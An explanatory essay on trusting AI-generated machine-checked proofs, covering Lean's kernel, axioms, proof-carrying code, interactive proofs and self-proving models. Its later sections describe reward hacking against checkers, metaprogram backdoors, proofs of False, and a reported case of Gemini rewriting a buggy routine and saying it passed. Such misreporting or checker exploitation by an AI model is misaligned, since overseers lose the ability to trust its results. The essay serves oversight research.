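# Accepting an AI's proof without inspecting how the AI found it

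## What a machine-checked proof is, and what it would replace

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can test every step. People write these arguments in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean or Rocq. The statements can be about numbers, shapes or programs, for instance that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list. The practice goes back to Automath, a language that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968. In *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (2022), Geuvers and Nederpelt call it the first working theorem prover. For most of the time since then, humans supplied the proofs and machines checked them, but AI systems now supply proofs too. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic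 formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean around the start of September 2026, and within days OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that it had also written out in Lean.

Such results leave an overseer, the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on an AI system's output, with an awkward choice. The prover (whoever or whatever produces the proof, here an AI system) may have found something no human could have found, after more reasoning than anyone can read. The overseer can try to follow some or all of that reasoning, or check only the result. The second option is attractive because checking a result sometimes takes far less work than finding it.

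### Finding and checking

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the number theorist Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. He could have divided by each prime up to the square root, which is just under 90, and found that 83 works after 22 failures. Instead he spent a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem. The cleverer method is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Checking these two factors takes the same single multiplication whether someone found them by this method, by trial division or by guessing, or copied them from someone else.

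The gap between finding factors and checking them widens with larger numbers. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, the economist William Stanley Jevons gave his readers the number 8,616,460,799 in the 1870s and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know its two factors. They are 89,681 and 96,079. A reader can confirm this with pencil and paper in a few minutes, whereas finding them by trial division takes more than 8,000 attempts. Pomerance points out that people who factor numbers can therefore manage without a theorem that their method works in general. The usual estimates of how long the fast methods take rest on an unproved assumption that certain auxiliary numbers behave as if they were random, but checking the factors doesn't depend on it.

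*Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), defines a certificate as a short object that witnesses a claim and that a verifier can check efficiently. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is composite, because 83 × 97 = 8051. A certificate supports one exact claim, so the claim that 83 and 97 are prime needs its own check.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, builds the class NP on this idea. Take a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each input *x*. The family belongs to NP if there are a polynomial *p* and a checking procedure *V*, whose running time is polynomial in the length of *x*, such that

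the answer for *x* is yes ⇔ there is some *w*, of length at most *p*(|*x*|), for which *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts.

The string *w* is the certificate. The problem "Does *n* have a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than *k*?" is in NP because *w* can be the divisor itself, which *V* checks with one division and two comparisons. For *n* = 8051 and *k* = 90, the certificate is 83. For *k* = 80, the answer is no and no certificate exists. A prover's failure to produce a certificate does not show that the answer is no, because the prover may have failed to find one that exists. The definition puts no limit on the effort of finding *w*. Whether every problem in NP can also be solved quickly is the open question of P versus NP.

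Formal proofs fit the pattern. When the question is whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols, the proof itself is the certificate. Lean fits it only loosely, because its checker also carries out computations that a proof calls for, and a short proof can call for a very long computation. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, acknowledges that an input can even be built on which the checker never finishes, but says this does not affect logical soundness. In such a case the overseer gets no answer rather than a wrong acceptance.

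### From source text to proof term

In Lean every proposition is a type. Programmers know types as kinds of value, such as "natural number" or "list"; the values of a proposition's type are its proofs, so that to prove a proposition is to construct a term of that type. An implication is then a type of functions, because a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Freer and Subramanian illustrate this with a theorem about "and", which in a slightly different wording reads:

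```lean
theorem swap {p q : Prop} (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states formally that for any propositions *p* and *q*, given a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", there is a proof of "*q* and *p*". The second line has Lean build that proof by splitting *h* into its two halves and joining them in the opposite order. The word `exact` is a tactic, a small program that constructs part of a proof.

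Lean first parses these characters into a syntax tree. The next stage is elaboration, the translation of the convenient language in which people write into a much simpler core language. The elaborator expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the writer left implicit. The angle brackets, for example, mean only "assemble the goal from these parts". Since the goal here is a conjunction, the elaborator replaces them with `And.intro`, the rule that makes an "and" out of two proofs. In slightly simplified notation, the outcome is this proof term:

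```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof passes, works out the type of this term, starting with its innermost parts. By assumption *h* has type `And p q`, so `And.right p q h` has type *q* and `And.left p q h` has type *p*. The rule `And.intro q p` takes a proof of *q* and then a proof of *p*, and yields a term of type `And q p`. The whole term is a function from proofs of "*p* and *q*" to proofs of "*q* and *p*". The kernel compares this type with the one in the theorem's statement and accepts the proof because they match. If the writer had put `h.left` first, `And.intro` would have received a proof of *p* where it required a proof of *q*, and Lean would have rejected the theorem.

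Some longer proofs contain arithmetical certificates. In the same lecture, a number *n* is odd if there is a *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, and the proof that 3 is odd consists of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 · 1 + 1. Freer and Subramanian also write the swap theorem in three styles and note that all three produce the same proof term. A mathematician, an automatic search procedure and a language model can likewise produce the same term, and the kernel checks it the same way whichever of them produced it.

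The reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. It can be that small because the elaborator does the difficult work beforehand. The kernel then checks every new definition and theorem, which catches the elaborator's mistakes in proofs. But the elaborator also translates the theorem's statement, and if the result is not the proposition the writer intended, the kernel will correctly check a proof of the wrong proposition.

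### Axioms, "sorry" and metaprograms

An axiom is a proposition that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. Propositional extensionality makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when they construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The axiom of choice supplies an element of any type that has one. Users may add their own axioms, but Lean cannot test whether these are consistent. Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, shows the danger with a two-line example. The first line declares as an axiom that False, the proposition with no proof, is true, and the second derives 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts this derivation, because 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom.

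A writer who has not yet proved a step can use the same mechanism honestly by putting the placeholder `sorry` in its place. Lean fills the gap with a special axiom from which anything follows, so the writer can work on the rest of the file. Freer and Subramanian give an example from March 2026 involving the Noperthedron, a solid through which nobody can cut a hole large enough for an identical solid to pass. The proof of this property divides a five-dimensional space of positions into about 18.7 million regions and checks each one. The Lean version had the continuous mathematics complete, with a single `sorry` in place of the computation.

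An overseer who receives a finished file needs to know what it assumes. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. The list matters because the editor can show a double blue tick, the usual sign of success, beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on uses `sorry`, according to the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs.

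A metaprogram is code inside a proof file that changes how Lean reads or builds the proof. It may define new notation, add a tactic or run a search. Mathematicians depend on metaprograms because nobody would write large proof terms by hand. Usually these programs don't need to be trusted, because even a badly written tactic must produce a proof term, which the kernel then checks. But metaprograms can also perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them. One could add a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check, or change the notation so that the statement on the screen means something else. Lean's developers therefore provide separate tools that run stored or exported proofs through the kernel again.

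### The de Bruijn criterion

Rechecking of this kind relies on the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if its proofs allow "independent checking by a small program" (Barendregt and Wiedijk, *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*). Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains the criterion by distinguishing the proof document, the script that someone wrote, from the proof object, the full low-level construction. The independent program checks only the proof object. The program's author can distrust the supplied proof completely and has to trust only the program and the logic.

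Some proof assistants do not keep proof objects. In the 1970s the computer scientist Robin Milner had machines with little more than a megabyte of memory, which proof objects soon filled. His Edinburgh LCF therefore carried out each step and then discarded it, keeping only the theorems. It held these in a protected data type whose values only the rules of inference could create. Paulson regards this as a sound way to guarantee that a system applies its rules correctly, but he concedes that a sceptic must trust the system's own kernel, because there is no proof object for a second program to check. This is a considerable drawback when the sceptic distrusts the prover.

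Lean keeps its proof terms, so independent kernels can recheck them, and people have written several. Lean (2026) lists the C++ kernel, two written in Rust and one written in Lean, along with a public site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that its authors might never have found alone. The kernel written in Lean is practical to use. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that it runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one and can check all of Mathlib, the community's mathematical library, which held more than 266,000 theorems in March 2026. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a checker, ammkrn judges that a determined amateur could do it, though it would take more than an afternoon.

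The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be worth believing. An independent check shrinks it but doesn't empty it. Lean's logic must still be consistent, the checker must implement that logic correctly, and the compiler, operating system and hardware must run the checker faithfully. The trusted base does not include the way the prover found the proof.

### What inspection covers, and what an overseer may want to know

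The alternative to checking the result is process inspection, which means examining how a system produced it. For an AI system, this can include the chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer), the messages that several AI agents exchanged, the tools they used, the files they opened and the experiments they ran, including failed ones. Researchers with access to the model can also examine the computation inside it. Reading the proof is a different activity, because the proof is part of what the system produced. Paulson still wants proof scripts to be legible, partly because a reader may notice that the steps do not follow the expected line and so discover a wrong definition, which a kernel cannot do.

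How useful either method is depends on what the overseer wants to know. The overseer may want to know whether the statement is true, as a mathematician would before using a lemma. A kernel's acceptance is more direct evidence on this question than on any other, provided that the formal statement expresses what people meant by it.

Another question is whether the product is safe to use, which differs from whether a theorem about it is true. Cedar, a language in which customers of Amazon Web Services write rules about who may access what, shows the difference. In such a system, a single "deny" rule should override every "allow", and Freer and Subramanian prove this for a toy version in a few lines. For the real language, Amazon's engineers wrote a 1,700-line model in Lean and 5,700 lines of proofs, and this work exposed four bugs that testing had missed. But the software that customers run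 is a separate program of 15,700 lines in Rust, linked to the model by a nightly run of 100 million tests that compare the two. Even where the proof is about the program itself, ammkrn notes, anyone who relies on the compiled version also relies on the compiler. A program can also do harm in a way that no theorem covers, for example by revealing a secret through the time it takes to respond.

The overseer may also want to know whether the AI that produced the proof can be trusted. An examiner who sees 83 × 97 on a pupil's sheet can be certain the answer is right and still wonder whether the pupil copied it, and whether to rely on the same pupil next time, when the answer may be harder to check. The overseer may likewise ask what else the AI did while it worked on the proof, or whether it would behave as well on a task that doesn't end in a proof.

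Distrust of whoever produced a proof can also be a reason to check the proof more carefully. Paulson imagines a contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system, cuts corners and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. In 2022 he thought that designing a proof assistant to guard against such people was close to paranoia. Lean's manual now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Freer and Subramanian describe the risk more mildly. They say a language model doesn't intend to deceive but will find unsound workarounds to make its code compile, and they recommend the same checks in either case. For the highest stakes, Lean's developers offer comparator, a tool that checks a proof that may be deceptive against a statement the overseer wrote separately. The overseer can then find out whether the theorem has been proved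 without first deciding whether to trust the proof's author.

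## The view that a checked proof is enough

On one view, an overseer can tell whether a theorem is true from the statement and the checker's result, without considering anything else about the prover. Freer and Subramanian take this view of Lean, writing that "the kernel's acceptance is the only standard that matters", though they add that a human must still review the statement.

The argument for this view has three premises. Let S be the claim the overseer cares about, stated in ordinary mathematical language, and let F be the formal statement.

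1. The checker accepts a proof of F only if F follows from the checker's axioms by its rules.
2. The axioms are sound: nothing false follows from them.
3. F means S.

If the checker accepts a proof of F, then F follows from the axioms, so F is true, and therefore S is true. None of the premises is about the prover, so the conclusion follows whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI system trying to deceive the overseer. An overseer who relied on an unchecked proof would have to believe that the prover is competent and honest, and would have good reason to inspect how it works.

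The premise that the checker accepts only correct proofs has to hold for every file anyone could submit, including one built to exploit a bug in the checker. A checker that is wrong about one file in a billion is excellent against honest mistakes but may be useless against a prover that searches for that file. People have found such bugs in real checkers.

The overseer doesn't have to be certain of the premises. Since together they imply S, the probability that S is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer puts the chance of a relevant checker bug at 1 in 1,000, of an unsound logic at 1 in 10,000 and of a mistranslated statement at 3 in 100. The sum is 3.11 percent, nearly all of it from the translation. Adding a second checker would hardly change this total, but having a second reader examine the statement might.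 If the prover also wrote the formal statement, its trustworthiness can matter too, because an untrustworthy prover makes a mistranslation more likely.

### The verifier checks the answer, the human checks the question

In a short essay from Stanford, *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) makes this the basis for overseeing AI. A colleague in his lab had worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim, trust the result and move on. Miranda replies that this worry treats all checking as one person reading large amounts of text. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem itself is short: for *n* greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If the proof is in Lean, Miranda would have the kernel check it, leaving a person to confirm only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

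Miranda doesn't think the human's part is easy. He calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, and he wants people to understand the definitions and assumptions as well as the statement. Fermat's theorem is an easy case because its statement needs little beyond whole numbers, addition and powers. Theorems in other fields rest on long chains of definitions, and the reader has to understand all of them correctly.

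He also makes a bolder claim, that if most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, including feelings, values and love, then many problems of oversight reduce to asking the right question. He calls this a "hot take" and doesn't show what such a formalization would look like. He raises Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and suggests that this may not matter if reality is continuous. That reply seems mistaken, because the theorem applies to Lean's logic whatever the physical world is like. Lean's proofs are finite strings of symbols, and its logic contains arithmetic. Still, incompleteness does little to weaken the three-premise argument, since it gives no reason to doubt a proof that an overseer already has. It does mean that the overseer will sometimes wait for a proof that cannot exist.

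### Programs from strangers

Computer scientists used the same argument in the 1990s to decide whether to run a stranger's program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, dealt with the privileged core of an operating system, which is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. In their method, proof-carrying code, the host publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program must attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.

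The usual alternative was a digital signature showing who had produced the program. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), calls this weak because it depends on personal authority, and even trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously. His main example is a routine in hand-optimized assembly language that sums the integers in a list. The host wants to run it inside a system for ML, a high-level programming language. A faulty routine could read memory it should not, or leave something other than an integer where ML expects one.

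Both sides first compute a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the routine obeys the policy. A simple program builds this formula from the instructions. For each instruction that reads memory, the program adds the requirement that the routine may read that address. For the loop, the supplier must provide an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. Here the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The formula requires that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees an integer result when the loop ends. The supplier then proves the formula, and the host checks the proof.

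The host computes the formula from the code it is about to run, so the supplier cannot attach a proof about a safer program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, the check usually fails, and Necula points out that when it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. The host has to trust its own policy and the programs that compute the formula and check the proof.

The policy in this example includes rules about how ML stores its data, which the logic assumes. A mistake in one of these rules would make the second premise false. Appel and Felty (1999) reduced this risk by having the supplier prove such rules as lemmas in a general-purpose logic, which leaves the host with fewer special assumptions to trust.

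### The Kepler conjecture

The best-known case for machine checking in mathematics began with an honest prover. The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 percent. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After several years the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

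By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. In ordinary notation, their theorem says that for every packing *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for all *r* ≥ 1,

|*V* ∩ *B*(*r*)| ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

Here *V* is the set of centres of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1, and *B*(*r*) is a ball of radius *r* around a fixed point. The left side counts the centres inside the ball. Each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4π*r*³/3, so π*r*³/√18 spheres would fill the fraction π/√18 of the ball. The term *cr*² allows for spheres near the edge and becomes negligible beside *r*³ as the ball grows.

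A sceptic can read the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture and the definitions it uses, and leave the rest to the proof-checking software. Hales had reorganized the argument before formalizing it, so Flyspeck did not certify the 1998 manuscript line by line, but that matters little to someone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

Flyspeck took more than a decade, and for a long time checking proofs this way took too much work for most people. In 2005 Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a blog post from the day after OpenAI's announcement in 2026, uses this figure to show how much has changed. It assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper, and compares this with the 17 hours OpenAI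 needed. The comparison is rough, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are machine time, whose cost the calculation leaves out. Even so, formal checking, which was once practical only for exceptional theorems, is now available for ordinary ones.

### Questioning the prover

So far the prover has handed over a finished proof. In an interactive proof, which theorists introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing power instead puts questions to a prover of unlimited power and then accepts or rejects its claim. Such a protocol must have two properties. Completeness means that, when the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. Soundness means that, when the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with a small probability *s*, the soundness error. In symbols, for every false claim *x* and every prover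 *P*,

Pr[*V* accepts *x* after questioning *P*] ≤ *s*.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming. Nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every pair that is not isomorphic.

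Take two graphs on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Graph A is a path, 1–2–3–4. Graph B is a star, with 1 joined to each of the others. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests the claim like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a fair coin and picks A for heads or B for tails.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether the result came from A or B.
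4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the prover receives the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. No point has three lines, so the graph cannot be a star and must have come from A. An honest prover can always answer correctly, because a renamed path is never a star. If the graphs have thousands of points, the verifier may have no way to tell them apart, but it only needs to compare the prover's answer with its own coin flip.

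Now suppose the claim is false because B is also a path, 1–3–2–4. Four named points can form 12 different paths, and random renaming produces each with probability 1/12 whether the verifier started from A or B. The path the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin, so any prover answers correctly with probability exactly 1/2. With a fresh coin each round, it passes two rounds with probability 1/4 and *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. For 20 rounds, that is 1 in 1,048,576.

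This probability comes from the verifier's coins and doesn't depend on how often provers cheat. The verifier must keep the coins secret, since a prover that could see them would pass every round. The coins must also be random. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a tool that checks system designs and certifies its results interactively, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier is randomized. If the prover could predict every question, it could send all its answers at once as an ordinary certificate.

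Paradise (2026), in the MIT lecture slides *Self-Proving Models*, recalls the theorem IP = PSPACE, by which every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof that uses randomness. But the theorem applies to computations with an exact mathematical description. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract in which a person must judge each passage. If the result depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all, and an earlier impossibility proof rules out an efficient protocol for the general case. Chen and colleagues find protocols for two special cases. In one, the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. In one version of the protocol for this case, the verifier can check a sample whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε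 instead of with the length of the contract, but that version protects only against provers with limited computing power.

People can also act as verifiers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) aim for "verifiability without transparency", in which a person decides whether to accept a claim by checking details on request, without access to the model's internals. They prove that the risk of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, given bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. In their example, a conference schedule has to meet *J* requirements, and checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/*J*. This test is much weaker than the one for graphs. If a schedule has 100 requirements and a single conflict, an organizer picking one requirement at random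 each time would need 459 checks to bring the risk of missing the conflict below 1 percent. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with language models as both prover and verifier, so nobody yet knows what the bounds on human mistakes would be. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model acting as verifier may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of the model's competence. In that case the soundness error is unknown, and the prover's persuasiveness matters again.

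### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) connected interactive proofs with the training of AI models. They start with a user who knows that a model gets 90 percent of algebra questions right but can't tell from that average whether to believe its answer to a particular question. They propose a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then proves it correct to a fixed verifier that people have written and analysed.

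Let μ be the distribution of questions. The model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer to a question drawn from μ with probability at least β. This describes the model's average performance, whereas soundness is a property of the verifier and holds for every question, every wrong answer and every prover. A β-self-proving model is therefore correct with probability at least β − *s*. More usefully, the user can rely on a particular accepted answer without knowing the model's average.

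The experiment used greatest common divisors. In an example from Paradise's slides, the model outputs 2 as the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78, with the numbers −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier confirms that 2 divides both 92 and 78 and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can exceed 2. The proof fits in one message, and the soundness error is zero.

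Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Trained on answers alone, it was right 99.8 percent of the time. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. A model trained this way was right 98.8 percent of the time but could prove only 60.3 percent of its answers, so the verifier rejected many correct ones. Adding Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, in which the model generates its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts, raised the proven share to 78.3 percent. Including intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm in the transcripts produced the highest share, 96.0 percent.

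The training method has since been widely adopted, but often without the guarantee. Researchers had already trained models to write proofs for Lean and other checkers, and Amit and colleagues count these as special cases of their definition. By their account, the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that Lambert and colleagues used for the Tülu 3 language models in November 2024 implements their second method with an added penalty, and many others have adopted it. But Paradise concedes in the slides that in this later work "Verifiers have rarely been provably sound". A model that learns to satisfy an unsound verifier may be learning to exploit it. Other researchers train the verifier as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, contrasts this with the hand-written verifiers of self-proving models. A learned verifier can be used where nobody knows how to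 write one, but its soundness then needs a separate argument.

Current models can also prove claims to verifiers they were not trained with, though not reliably. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, each with a verifier that has at most a 1 in 8 million chance of accepting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, passed 62 on average over three runs, including 21 of the 40 that needed several rounds of questions. In eight of the multi-round tasks, it found the right method but still failed, for example by breaking the protocol's rules. Every claim in the benchmark was true, so these failures left the overseer without an answer but did not mislead anyone.

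### What the argument does not claim

People who hold this view claim that an overseer who has good reason to believe the three premises needs no further information about the prover to believe S. They do not have to claim that the premises are true of any particular proof. Someone who disagrees has to show that one of the premises fails, or that the overseer needed to know something other than S.

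The second kind of objection can succeed even when the proof is flawless. Necula's policy for the list routine requires the routine to return an integer. A routine that ignored the list and always returned 0 would obey it, and so would one that looped forever without touching forbidden memory, because his theorem describes the result only if the program finishes. The proof establishes the safety the host asked for, but the host would need another theorem to know that the sum is right.

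The argument also doesn't cover the AI's other conduct. An AI that broke into someone's computers to get more processing power could produce the same proof as one that stayed within its limits. This is one reason some people would confine a powerful AI to a sealed system that lets out only checked proofs.

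## The views that a checked proof is not enough

People object to accepting a proof solely because it passed a checker for two different reasons. Some specialists in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check software and hardware, think a checker's verdict is worth much less when the prover is rewarded for passing. Others would want to know how an AI reached its result even if checkers never made mistakes.

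### When the prover earns a reward for passing

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Until now, verification has cost too much in labour. The proof for seL4, an operating system core of 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, about half a day's work for each line of C. Kleppmann expects language models to write such proofs cheaply within a few years. He isn't troubled that they make things up, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model must try again. Engineers could then stop reading AI-generated code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. He admits that specifications will become the hard part, but thinks the risk is manageable.

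AI companies, though, train language models by rewarding them when their output passes a test, and nobody trains a compiler that way. Suppose one attempt in a million happens to exploit an error in the checker. In ten million attempts, about ten false proofs will be rewarded, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. When the theorem is false, training can reinforce only exploits, because honest attempts earn nothing. Getting a reward in a way the designers didn't intend is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require any wish to deceive. In the slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, warns that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut" and calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety.

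In *Lies, damned lies, and proofs*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Max von Hippel and colleagues argue against trusting proofs too easily. They broadly agree that formal verification is a good use of AI, but they object to the assumption that formal work can't be careless. People can mislead with valid proofs, just as they can with accurate statistics.

A checked proof can fall short without any attack on the checker. Someone might prove that a translation from Python into Lean preserves what a program does, but only for programs that finish. That proof is little use if the original program might run forever. An AI may also replace the program it has to verify. Von Hippel and colleagues gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting routine that contained a deliberate mistake and asked for a test of it. The model rewrote the routine correctly, tested the new version and reported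 that it passed.

One hard example is a controller for a nuclear reactor. A theorem about the controller has to assume something about how the reactor's temperature varies. Including the physics makes the statement much longer, and reviewing it may become as difficult as reviewing the software. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to review a short statement instead of a long proof.

The post groups its warnings about untrustworthy provers under three headings: axioms, backdoors and proofs of False. The first warning is that an AI may make a proof easier by assuming something the overseer would not have allowed. The post's example is the axiom of choice, which can be used to prove that an object exists without giving any way to compute it. Such a proof doesn't help someone who needs a working algorithm. The example is weaker than it looks, because most mathematics in Lean uses this axiom,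 and a program can run correctly when only the proof of its correctness relies on choice. Choice is a problem when it supplies the object itself. An added axiom that contradicted the others would do far more damage, although an overseer could spot it by asking Lean for the list of axioms.

A backdoor is a feature that lets the author of a file get around the checks. ACL2, a proof assistant built on the programming language Lisp, lets a writer declare some code trusted, after which the writer is responsible for soundness. Von Hippel and colleagues use this feature to make ACL2 accept that 1 + 1 = 3. The feature also has legitimate uses, such as connecting a verified model to real software, and a careful reader would notice the declaration. Von Hippel and colleagues reply that they assume their coworkers are AIs that tend to reward hack, not competent or trustworthy people. Lean's metaprograms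 create similar backdoors.

A proof of False is an accepted proof of a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The public bug tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, had a label for these errors, with 74 closed reports and nine open ones when the post appeared. The count depends partly on how hard people have looked and is weak evidence of how often ordinary proofs fail. Von Hippel and colleagues couldn't yet name a case in which an obscure proof of False had contributed to anyone's mistaken confidence in a result, though they expected such cases to become more likely as the tools improved.

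Even so, they are trying to get AI to produce programs together with proofs that the programs are secure. They think this can work if people get much better at drawing out and testing specifications, and if they harden the checkers. Stronger automatic provers would also help, but they consider those a bonus. On this view, an overseer may rely on a proof only once both the checker and the statement can withstand a prover that will do anything to pass.

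Specialists disagree about how close Lean already is to that standard. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), von Hippel bets $256 against Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, that at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss on the community's chat forum, and whose flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw may lie in Lean or in the statement being proved.

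Von Hippel and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI models. Von Hippel, who has worked in computer security, doubts that anyone can find every hole in advance. Thomas thinks that cheating leaves traces. A metaprogram that changes how Lean reads a file has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Comparator also works from an exported copy of the proof that cannot run code, so experts can safely examine that copy in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel may be caught by one of these examinations, as a recent fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, was.

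Thomas's case depends partly on experts examining suspicious proofs after comparator has accepted them, so his winning the bet would not show that comparator is enough by itself. The terms also favour him in one respect, because von Hippel can't win on a flaw that nobody finds.

The two agree that the risk goes beyond any single proof, because a model that learned during training to defeat both Lean's kernel and the AI systems monitoring it could probably fool many people too. A better checker might catch that model's next false theorem, but it would not make the model more honest.

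### Supervising the process

One modest reason to look at a model's reasoning is to see how it interpreted the question. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a January 2026 message to a mailing list on system safety, favors DeepSeek and Kimi for mathematical problems because they show their chain of thought, which sometimes reveals that the model misread the question or made a simplification that doesn't apply. Someone who trusts checked proofs could welcome this use of the reasoning, since it helps a person check that the model proved the right statement.

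Stuhlmüller and Byun make a much broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which explains the approach of their organization, Ought, the developer of the research assistant Elicit. They distinguish outcome-based systems, which learn from how good their final results are, from process-based systems, which divide a task into steps that people can understand and whose reasoning people supervise. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* makes a narrower distinction, between feedback on a final result and feedback on each step of a chain of thought.

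Stuhlmüller and Byun expect AI systems to game outcome measures. Nobody can directly measure whether a plan avoided every side effect that people would have minded if they had understood it, so trainers use a substitute, such as a supervisor's rating. The substitute can't fully separate good plans from plans that only seem good. A more capable system will find more ways to raise the rating, and they think it will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is easier than doing the job well.

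They also point out that nobody can check the outcomes of many important tasks in time. A system that tries to hold people's attention gets feedback within minutes, but a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades gets none until they have passed. People already trust some work before they see its outcome. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

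Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a literature review in the same way, as something a person relies on because each step made sense. For example, someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements first makes the question precise and searches for studies. They keep only randomized trials and analyses of several trials, with participants similar enough to them, and combine the results. If no studies qualify, they loosen the question and search again.

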